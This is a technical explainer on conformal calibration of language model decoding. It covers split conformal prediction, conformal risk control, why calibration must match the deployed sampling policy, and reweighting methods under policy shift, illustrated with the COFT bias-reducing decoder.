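# Exchangeability in conformal calibration of language model decoding: why calibration must use the deployed policy, and what to do when it does not

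## What conformal calibration promises and where the decoding policy enters

Conformal calibration keeps a prediction system's error rate below a level that the user chooses in advance. The user runs the system on held-out examples with known answers, measures how badly each answer fits the system's output, and sets a threshold from those measurements. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began to develop the underlying theory, conformal prediction, in the late 1990s (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, *Conformal Risk Control*, 2022). The model may be inaccurate or overconfident, and the data may follow any distribution, but the examples must be exchangeable, which means that reordering the calibration examples and the deployed example doesn't change their joint distribution. With a language model, an example usually contains text that the model generated, so exchangeability also depends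 on how that text was generated.

### From prompt to text

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It assigns a number called a logit to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the prefix (the text generated so far), and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. A sampler then draws the next token. Dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax concentrates probability on the most likely tokens if the temperature is below 1 and spreads it out if the temperature is above 1. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1.

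Suppose four tokens could start an answer, with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 at temperature 1. Temperature 0.5 squares these numbers before rescaling, which gives about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01. With top-p at 0.9, the sampler keeps three tokens at temperature 1 but only two at temperature 0.5, so the third token goes from starting about one answer in six to starting none.

Decoding settings include temperature, top-p, top-k (a cap on the number of candidate tokens), the number of samples and the maximum length. The decoding policy is the whole rule that turns a prompt into text: the model, the prompt template, the decoding settings, any filters, any fallback for when a filter rejects everything, and the stopping rule. A rollout is one complete generation from a prompt.

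### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction, the commonly used version, keeps the calibration data separate from the training data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes it in four steps. A model that answers multiple-choice questions can serve as an example.

1. Take a measure of the model's uncertainty, such as the probability it gives to each option.
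2. Define a nonconformity score, a number that is larger the worse a candidate answer fits the prediction. One minus the option's probability will do.
3. Score the correct answer on each of n held-out questions, and take as threshold q the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ in ascending order. The brackets mean rounding up, and α is the miscoverage level, the largest error rate the user accepts.
4. For a new question, return every option whose score is at most q. These options form the prediction set.

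With 99 calibration scores and α = 0.10, the position is 100 × 0.90 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.82, the prediction set contains every option that the model gives a probability of at least 0.18. The set may contain one option for an easy question and four for a hard one.

The n + 1 in the formula counts the deployed example along with the n calibration examples. With 100 calibration scores and a 90 percent target, taking the 90th smallest score would give coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1 percent, so the formula takes the 91st. The n + 1 also limits how small α can usefully be. If α is below 1/(n + 1), which is 1 percent for 99 scores, no calibration score is high enough, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains everything.

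The method remains valid even when the score is poor. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random noise would give valid sets, though they would be too large to be useful.

### The rank argument

Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the correct answer. To prove that coverage is at least 1 − α, let S, which the user cannot compute, be the score of the correct answer to the deployed question, and suppose no two scores tie.

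1. The prediction set contains the correct answer exactly when S ≤ q.
2. Put S together with the 99 calibration scores. S is at most the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when S is among the 90 smallest of all 100.
3. S is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. **(This line uses exchangeability.)**
4. The probability that S takes one of the lowest 90 ranks is therefore 90/100.

For general n, the last line gives ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1).

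Every line except line 3 is arithmetic or a definition. Line 3 holds because reordering the scores does not change their joint distribution, so the deployed example is no more likely than any other to rank highest. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a sequence of random variables as exchangeable if every permutation of it has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Exchangeable variables can also depend on one another, as names drawn from a hat without replacement do, but they must be identically distributed. If deployed examples tend to score higher than calibration examples, S falls in the top ten ranks more than a tenth of the time and the calculation in line 4 no longer applies.

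### What the 90 percent averages over

The probability in the rank argument is marginal, meaning that it averages over the draw of the calibration set and the deployed example, including any randomness in sampling text. It does not provide two guarantees that users often want.

The 90 percent coverage is an average over all inputs and may not hold for each kind of input. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population split into two groups, one with 90 percent of the members and the other with 10 percent. Prediction sets that always cover the larger group and never the smaller one have 90 percent coverage overall. Guaranteeing the target coverage for every single input is impossible in general. Campos and colleagues describe a workable substitute, which is to compute a separate threshold for each category, such as each label or feature value. The categorised data must then be exchangeable, and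 each category needs enough calibration examples of its own.

The 90 percent guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so the coverage from any one set can be higher or lower. A set with unusually hard questions produces a high threshold and extra coverage, while a set with unusually easy ones produces a low threshold and less coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates show that if examples are independent and scores have no ties, coverage for a fixed calibration set follows a Beta(n + 1 − l, l) distribution, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds that the Beta distribution is a lower bound when it is not exact, as with tied scores. For 99 scores and α = 0.10, the distribution is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. Roughly 16 percent of calibration sets will have a true coverage below 87 percent, and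 about 6 percent will have one below 85 percent, even when exchangeability holds.

A finite test set adds noise to the observed coverage. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows that under exchangeability the number of covered examples in a test batch follows a Beta-Binomial distribution. With 99 calibration examples and 100 test examples, the standard deviation of the observed coverage rises to about 4.2 points, so 86 covered answers out of 100 is an ordinary result and does not prove that exchangeability failed. With 1,000 calibration examples, the true coverage typically lies between 88 and 92 percent, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates recommend a calibration set of about that size. A shortfall of five points on a large test set then needs an explanation.

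### Conformal risk control

Missing the correct answer is often the wrong measure of error for generated text. For example, a summary with one unsupported sentence out of twenty is better than one with ten. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced, replaces the miscoverage event with a loss that can take any value up to a bound B, and controls the expected loss.

Let λ be the threshold, with larger values more conservative, and let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration example i when the user applies threshold λ. The rule is to choose

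λ̂ = the smallest λ for which (L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra B counts the test example's unknown loss as the largest possible. With 99 calibration examples, losses between 0 and 1 and α = 0.10, their total loss may be at most 9. If the loss is 1 for a missed answer and 0 otherwise, at most nine scores may lie above the threshold, so the threshold is again the 90th smallest score. Split conformal prediction is therefore the special case with this loss.

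The guarantee is that the expected loss on the deployed example is at most α. Like marginal coverage, it averages over calibration sets, so a particular λ̂ may have a true risk somewhat above α. The proof compares λ̂ with the threshold the user would have chosen if the deployed example's loss had also been available. Exchangeability makes that example's loss curve equally likely to be any of the n + 1 curves, so its expected loss at that threshold is the average over all n + 1, which is at most α.

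The other half of the proof needs the loss to be monotone, meaning that raising λ never increases it. Since λ̂ is always at least as conservative as the hypothetical threshold, its loss is then no higher. The most conservative setting must also meet the target.

A loss can easily fail to be monotone. Suppose a filter deletes every claim in a summary whose confidence falls below λ. Raising λ never increases the number of false claims left, but it can increase the proportion of remaining claims that are false. For example, if three claims remain and one is false, deleting a true one raises the proportion from a third to a half. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for non-monotone losses, the rule's expected loss can be arbitrarily close to B, whatever α the user chose. Their simplest repair is to replace the loss at each λ with the largest loss at that λ or any more conservative one. This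 restores the guarantee but makes the filter much less useful if the original loss was far from monotone.

Two papers from 2026 relax the requirement further. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) bounds the excess risk by the stability of the selection rule, meaning how much the loss changes when one example is removed from the calibration set. For a general bounded loss, with thresholds restricted to a grid and independent examples, the excess shrinks roughly as 1/√n. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also gives finite-sample guarantees on a grid, if the calibration sample is large enough relative to the number of grid points. Both papers remove a condition on the shape of the loss, but a change of policy can still invalidate their guarantees, which require either exchangeability between calibration and deployment or an explicit correction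 for the shift.

### The policy is part of the example

In the multiple-choice illustration the answer options were fixed, and the model only had to assign probabilities to them. A change of sampling temperature would not matter there if the user computed the scores from the same probabilities as before, although a new model or a new prompt template would. Generated text is different. The calibration example now consists of a prompt x, a rollout w and whatever reference or human judgement the score needs. The probability of drawing a particular prompt and rollout is

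P(x) × π(w | x),

where P is the distribution of prompts and π is the decoding policy. Exchangeable prompts settle only the first factor. Both the prompt distribution and the policy must match between calibration and deployment, and so must the way references or judgements arise.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that every prompt is the same question, so the prompts are exchangeable, and that the first token is one of the four above, sampled without top-p. If the user calibrates at temperature 0.5 and deploys at temperature 1, the fourth token opens about 0.7 percent of calibration rollouts and 5 percent of deployed ones. If that token leads to a false answer, the false answer is about seven times as common in deployment as in calibration. A larger calibration set cannot correct for this, because the extra examples also come from the policy at temperature 0.5.

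Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) specify what has to match in *COFT*, a decoding method that filters candidate tokens to reduce social bias. Its guarantee assumes that the calibration prefixes come from the deployed policy: the same filter, the same fallback for steps at which the filter leaves no token, the same temperature, top-p and top-k, and the same tie-breaking rules. They note that if the prefixes come from the unfiltered base model, this assumption may fail and the user must recalibrate or correct for the difference. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) assumes that any trained model involved in the loss stays fixed and that exchangeability holds conditionally on that model's training data. An unannounced update to the weights after calibration breaks this assumption even if every sampling setting is unchanged.

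If the calibration and deployed policies differ, the proof of coverage no longer applies, but coverage may not fall. Lowering the temperature at deployment can make scores smaller than they were in calibration, so the sets cover more often than the target rate and are larger than necessary. How far coverage can fall depends on how much the two score distributions differ.

The usual correctness check will not reveal a mismatch between the calibration policy and the deployed one. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend splitting the available data at random many times, calibrating on one part and measuring coverage on the other. This tests the code well, but a random split makes the two parts exchangeable by construction. If all the rollouts came from last month's policy, average coverage will therefore be correct whatever policy is running today. Testing the deployment requires fresh rollouts from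 the deployed policy, with references or judgements attached.

### Tokens, rollouts and prompts

Campos and colleagues call exchangeability unrealistic for many language applications and incompatible with the conditional nature of most text generation. They are right about the tokens within one rollout, since each token depends on those before it and shuffling them would produce a different text. The objection is much weaker when the unit of calibration is larger than a token, and guarantees for language models differ in which unit they use.

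Under a per-token guarantee, the set of permitted tokens at step t contains the correct next token with probability at least 1 − α. This assumes that a correct next token exists, which is doubtful for text with no reference to compare it with. The guarantee also requires the contexts at step t, one from each calibration rollout and one from the deployed rollout, to be exchangeable together with their correct next tokens. Each context is a prompt plus a prefix that the policy wrote, so by step 50 a small difference in policy could have changed the prefix at any of 49 earlier steps. Late positions also have few examples, since many rollouts have already ended. Fayyazi and colleagues deal with this by sharing thresholds across bins of eight positions. This is a reasonable workaround, but the rank argument does not apply directly to the pooled scores, because scores from the same rollout depend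 on one another and scores at different positions may follow different distributions.

Per-token guarantees also weaken as the sequence gets longer. If each of T tokens has an error probability of at most α, the union bound (the chance of any error is at most the sum of the separate chances) guarantees an error-free sequence with probability at least 1 − Tα. COFT's experiments used α = 0.10 and up to 256 tokens, and at 256 tokens this bound is far below zero, so it guarantees nothing. A 90 percent guarantee for all 256 tokens would require an α of about 0.0004 at each step and at least 2,559 calibration scores per position for the threshold to be finite.

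A whole-rollout guarantee avoids the sum by giving each rollout a single score, the largest of its token scores. Calibrating on these maxima gives a threshold, and with probability at least 1 − α, every token score in a new rollout stays below it. The rollouts must be exchangeable, but the tokens within each one may depend on each other in any way. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, use the same construction in control engineering, where the sequence is a controlled system's path through time and the score is its largest state-estimation error. They require the calibration rollouts and the future rollout to come from the same closed-loop process, and they recalibrate when the sampling interval changes. Text generation is also a closed loop, since each sampled token becomes input to the next step. Fayyazi and colleagues, who offer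 the maximum score as an extension of COFT, therefore rule out any change of temperature between calibration and deployment. The length limit must also stay fixed, because extending rollouts from 256 to 512 tokens can raise their maximum scores but cannot lower them.

The calibration rollouts should each come from a different prompt. Three rollouts from each of 33 prompts give 99 scores, but the three scores from each prompt are related, and a rollout from a new prompt belongs to none of these groups. Line 3 of the rank argument then fails even though the policy is unchanged.

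Many systems produce several rollouts for each prompt and then filter or rank them. For these systems, the natural unit is the prompt together with everything the policy did in response to it. Suppose a system samples 20 answers and returns those whose nonconformity score is below a threshold, and the user wants at least one acceptable answer among them. The score for a prompt is the smallest score among its acceptable samples. The prompts, together with their whole batches of 20, must be exchangeable. Samples within a batch may even be generated one after another with knowledge of the earlier ones, because the batch counts as one example. Cutting the batch to ten changes the policy, since the smallest score among fewer samples can only be equal or higher. If ten or more of 99 calibration prompts produced no acceptable sample, no threshold can deliver 90 percent, because filtering cannot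 return an acceptable answer that was never generated.

A per-prompt guarantee of this kind still averages over prompts. To get a guarantee for a single prompt, the user could calibrate on repeated rollouts from that prompt alone, which are exchangeable if the policy draws them independently. This requires a new set of judged rollouts for each prompt, so it is practical only when the same prompt recurs many times.

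## How a policy mismatch lowers coverage and how reweighting restores it

After a change of policy, coverage depends on how often the new policy reaches contexts where the correct output has a high nonconformity score. An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose every prefix is either easy or hard, and the correct next token's score is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 after an easy prefix and between 0 and 1 after a hard one. The calibration policy produces a hard prefix 20 percent of the time. Calibration data is unlimited, so the threshold is exactly the 90th percentile of the calibration scores.

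All the easy scores and half the hard ones lie below 0.5. Together they make up 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90 of the total, so the threshold is 0.5. If the deployed policy produces hard prefixes with frequency h, coverage at this threshold is 1 − h/2, because the only misses are hard scores above 0.5.

A deployed policy with 60 percent hard prefixes therefore has 70 percent coverage, and its error rate is three times the one the user accepted. If only 5 percent of the prefixes are hard, coverage is 97.5 percent. A threshold of about 0.46 would then be enough for 90 percent coverage, so the prediction sets at 0.5 are larger than necessary.

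### Two bounds on miscoverage

A user who knows something about how far the policies differ can bound the loss of coverage without knowing the scores under the deployed policy. Let A be the event that the correct output's score exceeds the threshold. Calibration ensures that A has probability at most α for an example from the calibration policy. If the deployed example is independent of the calibration set, the user can treat the threshold as a fixed number and average over calibration sets at the end.

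The first bound uses the total variation distance d, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. Since A is an event,

P_deployed(A) ≤ P_calibration(A) + d ≤ α + d.

The second bound uses the density ratio w(z), the probability of an example z under deployment divided by its probability under calibration. Let ρ be the largest value of this ratio. Summing over the examples in A gives

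P_deployed(A) = Σ w(z) P_calibration(z) ≤ ρ P_calibration(A) ≤ ρα.

In the example with 60 percent hard prefixes, the total variation distance between the two mixes of prefixes is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the first bound is 0.5. The density ratio is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for easy prefixes and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for hard ones, so the second bound is 3 × 0.10 = 0.3, which equals the true miscoverage. The second bound is exact because every miss follows a hard prefix, where the ratio is largest.

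The total variation bound also becomes exact if the user measures the distance between the two policies' score distributions instead of their prefix distributions. The deployed policy puts 30 percent of its scores above 0.5 and the calibration policy puts 10 percent there, so the distance is 0.2 and the bound on miscoverage is 0.3. But measuring that distance requires the scores of correct outputs under the deployed policy, and a user who has those can recalibrate.

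Neither bound is always tighter. If 1 percent of the new policy's rollouts are texts that the old policy wrote once in a million rollouts, ρ is 10,000 and the ratio bound is useless, while the total variation bound is about 0.11. For small α, the ratio bound tends to be tighter. At α = 0.01, a ratio of 3 gives a bound of 0.03, while a total variation distance of 0.4 gives a bound of 0.41.

The ratio bound also suggests calibrating at α/ρ as a simple precaution. With ρ = 3, this means calibrating for a 3.3 percent error rate, which raises the threshold to 0.833 and gives the policy with 60 percent hard prefixes exactly 90 percent coverage. The precaution usually gives more coverage than needed, because it treats every miss as if it fell where the ratio is largest. For the policy with 5 percent hard prefixes, ρ is about 1.19 and the threshold is 0.58, although 0.46 would be enough.

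Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) derive the same bound for subgroups in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*. They control errors in the fields of language-model agents' tool calls, such as the account and the amount in a payment call. If a share p of all fields has a given role and the overall error rate is at most α, the error rate within that role can reach α/p. This is the ratio bound for a deployment containing only that role, where the density ratio is 1/p. Fields that set the target of an action make up about 12 percent of the fields in their data, so an overall error budget of 1 percent allows errors in about 8 percent of target fields. With an overall budget of 10 percent on InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, the violation rate across all fields was only 2.9 percent, but the system let through every attacked target field.

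### Fixed weights and the coverage gap

Both bounds assume that the deployed example is independent of the calibration set. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, drop this assumption. They give each calibration example i a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen before seeing the data, and give the deployed example weight 1. The threshold is then a weighted quantile of the scores. The coverage gap, meaning the amount by which coverage falls short of 1 − α, satisfies

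coverage gap ≤ Σ vᵢ · d(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ vᵢ).

Z is the sequence of calibration examples followed by the deployed one, Zⁱ is the same sequence with example i and the deployed example swapped, and d is the total variation distance between their distributions. If the data are exchangeable, swapping doesn't change the distribution, so the gap is zero for any choice of weights. With all weights equal to 1, the method is ordinary conformal prediction, so the inequality also limits how much coverage a mismatch can remove when the user doesn't correct for it.

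For independent examples, Barber and colleagues show that d(Z, Zⁱ) is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between example i's distribution and the deployed one. In the easy/hard example this is 0.8 − 0.16 = 0.64, so the bound on miscoverage is 0.74. This is looser than the 0.5 above because a swap changes two positions. A stronger version of the bound compares only the scores. The same formula then gives 0.36, so miscoverage is at most 0.46. Barber and colleagues expect the gain to be large when examples have many dimensions, as generated text does, because one score contains much less information about its source than a whole text.

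Fixed weights are useful when a calibration log mixes several policies. Suppose 300 rollouts come from the current policy and 700 from an older one that differs from it as in the example. With equal weights, the bound on the coverage gap is 700 × 0.64/1,001, or about 0.45. Giving the old rollouts weight 0.1 reduces the bound to about 0.12. Giving them weight 0 makes the bound zero but leaves only 300 rollouts for calibration. Choosing these weights doesn't require a density ratio, only a sense of which rollouts are closer to current practice. For gradual drift, Barber and colleagues suggest weights that decay with age. On electricity-use data from Australia, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90 percent target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to the target. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) applies such weights to expected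 losses.

If every calibration rollout comes from the old policy, fixed weights do not help. Lowering them all together only increases the relative weight of the deployed example, whose unknown score is treated as infinite. If they are lowered far enough, the threshold becomes infinite too.

### Weighted conformal prediction

A user who knows the density ratio can restore the target coverage exactly. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) keeps the rank argument but replaces its claim that the deployed score is equally likely to take any rank. For independent examples, the replacement takes three steps.

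1. Write down all n + 1 examples, z₁ to zₙ₊₁, without recording which one came from deployment.
2. If zₖ is the deployed example, the probability of the data is P_deployed(zₖ) times the product of P_calibration over the other n examples. This equals w(zₖ) times the product of P_calibration over all n + 1.
3. That last product is the same for every k, so the probability that zₖ is the deployed example is w(zₖ) / (w(z₁) + … + w(zₙ₊₁)).

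If the policies match, every w is 1 and each example has probability 1/(n + 1), as in the ordinary argument. If they differ, the user adds up the normalised weights of the calibration examples in order from the smallest score, and sets the threshold at the first score where the total reaches 1 − α. The normalisation includes the deployed example's weight, which is assigned to a score of infinity. Coverage is then at least 1 − α for any number of calibration examples.

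In the easy/hard example, the weights are 0.5 and 3. Easy prefixes make up 80 percent of the calibration data, so they carry 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the weight, and hard ones carry 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. These shares match the mix under deployment. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* illustrates the method with two similar groups. The threshold q solves 0.4 + 0.6q = 0.90, so q = 0.833. This returns coverage to 90 percent, but the higher threshold also makes the sets larger. If the score is one minus a token's probability, the old threshold included tokens with a probability of at least 0.50, and the new one includes any token above about 0.17.

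Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise. In each of 5,000 random splits, they resampled the test points so that some kinds of measurement became more common than in calibration. At a 90 percent target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2 percent of unshifted test points and 82.2 percent of shifted ones. Weighting with the true ratio raised coverage of the shifted points to 90.8 percent, but coverage varied more between splits than without the shift.

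The extra variation arises because a few heavily weighted examples do most of the work. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

With weights 0.5 and 3, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 9 = 2, so n_eff is half of n. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) also describes the drawback of reweighting as a smaller sample and less reliable coverage.

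The formula is only a rule of thumb, and it is too optimistic in this example. With 1,000 calibration rollouts, the usual variance formula for a weighted average gives coverage a standard deviation of about 1.6 points across calibration sets. An unweighted sample of 500 would give 1.3 points, and one of only about 350 would give 1.6. This happens because all the misses follow hard prefixes, so the examples that determine the threshold also have the large weights.

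The 90 percent coverage is still an average over calibration sets. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) bounds coverage for the particular data a user has drawn, again assuming a known ratio.

### What the weights must get right

The user must know the density ratio up to a factor that is the same for every prompt, because normalising the weights removes such a factor. If the new policy rejects unsuitable answers and samples again, each accepted answer's probability is its original probability divided by the prompt's acceptance rate. This rate differs between prompts, so normalising the weights does not remove it and the user has to estimate it.

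Tibshirani and colleagues note that when the ratio is unknown, a large set of unlabelled inputs from deployment may be enough to estimate it. For a language model, these would be new rollouts, which are easy to collect because they need no references or human judgements. One method is to train a classifier to tell old rollouts from new ones and convert its odds into weights.

Wrong weights can lower coverage even when the distribution has not changed. Barber and colleagues point out that this form of weighting loses its guarantee if the data were exchangeable after all. Suppose the user expects the share of hard prefixes to fall to 5 percent and weights accordingly, but it stays at 20 percent. The threshold drops to 0.46 and coverage falls to 83 percent. Without weighting, coverage would have stayed at 90 percent.

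Weighting also requires that, in a given context, the correct output and therefore its score have the same distribution as before. In the example, hard prefixes must stay as hard as they were. If the scores after a hard prefix moved to the range from 0.2 to 1, the weighted threshold of 0.833 would give 87.5 percent coverage, and no choice of prefix weights based on the old scores would reveal the problem. A new grading guideline could cause this by changing which outputs count as correct.

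Finally, the calibration policy must be able to produce everything the deployed policy can produce. Both policies must also be fixed before calibration, a condition that decoders don't meet if their threshold changes what they sample.

### How weights grow with length

When only the decoding settings change, a user who can read the logits can compute the weights exactly, unlike in most applications of weighted conformal prediction. The prompt's probability is the same under both policies and cancels, so a rollout's weight is the product, over its tokens, of each token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. For long rollouts, this product can become very large or very small.

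Suppose calibration samples freely at temperature 1 and deployment adds top-p at 0.9. If the kept tokens at a step have total probability K, each kept token has ratio 1/K, which is at most 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11, and each discarded token has ratio 0. After T tokens, the largest possible weight is (1/0.9)^T. At α = 0.10, the ratio bound on miscoverage exceeds 1 once T reaches 22, so it no longer guarantees any coverage.

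If the kept probability is exactly 0.9 at every step, a free rollout has a 0.9^T chance of containing no discarded token. The table shows what happens to 1,000 free rollouts.

| Tokens | Largest weight | Ratio bound on miscoverage | Rollouts with non-zero weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 900 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.29 | 349 |
| 20 | 8.2 | 0.82 | 122 |
| 22 | 10.2 | above 1 | 98 |
| 50 | 194 | above 1 | 5 |

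About 12 percent of rollouts survive 20 tokens and 0.5 percent survive 50. The total variation bound is also uninformative by 22 tokens, because the distance d is 1 − 0.9^T and α + d also passes 1 at that length. At 256 tokens, the length limit Fayyazi and colleagues used with top-p 0.9 in their experiments, the largest weight would be about 500 billion. They propose the ratio bound to correct their constrained decoder when calibration and deployment differ. For a per-token guarantee at step t, the weight depends only on the t − 1 tokens of the prefix, so early positions are affected much less than late ones.

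All surviving rollouts in this example have the same weight, so weighted calibration is the same as discarding the rest and calibrating normally on the survivors. At α = 0.10, a finite threshold needs at least nine scores. The user must draw about 1,750 free rollouts of 50 tokens to expect nine survivors, and about 194,000 to expect 1,000. Only the survivors need human judgement, but sampling 1,000 rollouts from the deployed policy gives the same kind of data with far less computation.

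More rollouts often survive on real text, because top-p discards very little when a model is nearly certain of the next token. With an average kept probability of 0.97, about 22 percent of rollouts would survive 50 tokens, though only about 0.04 percent would survive 256.

A temperature change discards no tokens, but it still makes the weights more uneven as the sequence grows. Suppose every step repeats the earlier choice between tokens with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. If the user calibrates at temperature 1 and deploys at 0.5, the average squared weight grows by a factor of about 1.17 per token, and after 20 tokens the effective sample size is 4.5 percent of n. Calibrating at 0.5 and deploying at 1 raises the factor to 1.46 and leaves only about 0.05 percent of n, because rollouts from a narrow policy contain few examples of what a broader policy writes.

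Coarser weights are one way to slow this growth. In the easy/hard example, the score depends only on the type of prefix, so weights of 0.5 and 3 are enough however long the prefix is. In a real system, the user would need a summary of the context, such as its topic or the model's entropy, chosen so that the scores given that summary have the same distribution under both policies. This assumption is hard to check without judged rollouts from the new policy.

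A user who knows both policies in advance can instead draw each calibration rollout from one or the other with equal probability. The density ratio of either policy to this mixture never exceeds 2, whatever the text's length, because the mixture gives every text at least half the probability that either policy gives it. The same calibration set can then be used for both policies, with separate weights for each.

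### Text the calibration policy never writes

In the reverse of the top-p example, calibration uses top-p at 0.9 and deployment samples freely. Any text containing a token that top-p discards then has probability zero in calibration, so its density ratio is infinite. If the kept tokens have a total probability of 0.9 at each step, 88 percent of deployed rollouts contain at least one discarded token after 20 steps, and 99.5 percent do after 50. Reweighting cannot correct for these rollouts because the calibration set has no scores for them.

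In the easy/hard example, suppose the calibration policy never writes a hard prefix, so the threshold is 0.45. A deployed policy with 60 percent hard prefixes would get 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 63 percent coverage, but the user could not know this because calibration never observed the hard scores. In the worst case, every hard score would lie above the threshold, and coverage would be 36 percent, a miscoverage of 0.64. The ratio bound is infinite here, but the total variation bound still applies and limits miscoverage to 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, which is close to the worst case.

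If the system can recognise an unsupported text, for example by checking whether each token would have passed the old top-p rule, it can decline to give a prediction set or return every candidate. The weighted method also returns every candidate, because an infinite weight on the deployed example makes the threshold infinite. This preserves coverage, but after 50 free tokens nearly every set would be uninformative. Widening the calibration policy before collecting rollouts or recalibrating avoids the problem.

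### Finite-sample risk control with weights

The guarantee of weighted conformal prediction for the miscoverage event holds however large the weights are, but large weights make the threshold unstable or infinite. In recent results for more general losses, the guarantee includes an explicit term for how much large weights weaken it.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* multiplies each calibration loss by its density ratio and chooses a setting from a grid of m values. If losses are at most B and weights at most W, the expected loss under deployment can exceed α by

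WB√(log(2m)/(2n)) + WB/(2√(2n log(2m))),

plus a term that shrinks exponentially with n and covers the chance that no setting on the grid passes the test. The most conservative setting must also have a true risk below α by some margin. With B = 1, a grid of 100 settings and 10,000 examples, the displayed excess is 1.8 points without a shift. At the easy/hard example's largest weight of 3 it is 5.3 points, and at the weight of 8.2 for 20 tokens of top-p it is 14.6, more than the whole error budget at α = 0.10. Because the excess is proportional to W and falls only with the square root of n, tripling the largest weight requires nine times as much data.

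Capping the weights reduces this term but biases the result. In the easy/hard example, cutting the weight of 3 to 2 in weighted conformal prediction raises the effective sample size from 50 to 64 percent of n, but lowers the threshold to 0.80 and coverage to 88 percent. Estimated weights introduce a similar error. For any fixed setting, the estimated risk is off by at most B times the average absolute error in the weights, but the paper does not establish how this error affects a setting chosen from the data.

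The largest weight can be a pessimistic measure if few examples have weights close to it. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) replaces it with the sum of squared weights, for losses that never increase as the prediction set grows. The paper also gives a stronger kind of guarantee. With a chosen probability, such as 90 percent, the true risk stays at or below α at every point as the calibration set grows, not only on average over calibration sets.

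The method subtracts a safety margin from α before choosing the threshold. When the weights average 1, the margin is roughly proportional to 1/√n_eff, where n_eff is the effective sample size. For the easy/hard example with 10,000 rollouts and 90 percent confidence, the margin is about 3.4 points if the user tunes the method to that sample size. Without a shift it would be about 0.7 points. Most of the difference comes from the proof, where the bound uses the small variance of rare errors when there is no shift but the squared weights when there is one. In a simulated regression with a known shift, Hultberg and colleagues found that the error rate approached its target much more slowly than without the shift. They also require exact weights and leave misspecified ones as an open problem.

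Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, study a system that must answer at least a fraction β of queries while keeping the error rate among its answers at or below α. They prove that when only an upper limit on the weights is known, no procedure can match what is possible with known weights across all shifts within that limit, however much data it has. Adding assumptions about the form of the shift makes certification possible again, but in 1,024 synthetic settings their method certified the system in only 8 with estimated weights, compared with 583 with exact weights. Neither version issued a false certificate.

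Liu and colleagues also find that the global effective sample size poorly predicts how much labelled data their method needs. In one family of simulations, its rank correlation with the required sample was 0.03, against 0.94 for a similar quantity computed only over the queries the system answers. Large weights on queries the system declines add little to the required sample. On a real shift, between the question-answering datasets SQuAD and NewsQA, the method did not certify the system.

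## A constrained decoder calibrated on unconstrained rollouts

A constrained decoder forbids a language model from writing certain tokens at each step. Developers often add the constraint to a model they already use, so they may have labelled rollouts from the unconstrained model and want to calibrate on those. Fayyazi and colleagues, who presented the bias-reducing decoder COFT at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, explicitly warn against this. COFT's conformal threshold determines which tokens the model may write, so it also affects the text on which later scores depend.

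### How COFT chooses a token

COFT runs one model on the original prompt and on a masked copy, in which neutral placeholder tokens replace sensitive words such as pronouns or the names of ethnic groups. Each sensitive word gets as many placeholders as it has tokens, so positions in the two versions stay aligned. The user lists the sensitive words or lets entity-recognition software find them.

1. The model computes next-token probabilities for both versions, given the same prefix.
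2. COFT fuses the two by averaging their logits, with weight λ on the masked version and 1 − λ on the original.
3. Each token gets the nonconformity score 1 minus the smaller of its fused and masked probabilities.
4. The filter keeps tokens whose score is at most the calibrated threshold q. These are the tokens for which both probabilities are at least τ = 1 − q.
5. COFT samples from the kept tokens in proportion to their fused probabilities. If the filter keeps none, COFT falls back on the argmax, the token with the highest fused probability.

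COFT appends the chosen token to both versions and repeats the process. It never samples from the masked version, which serves only for comparison.

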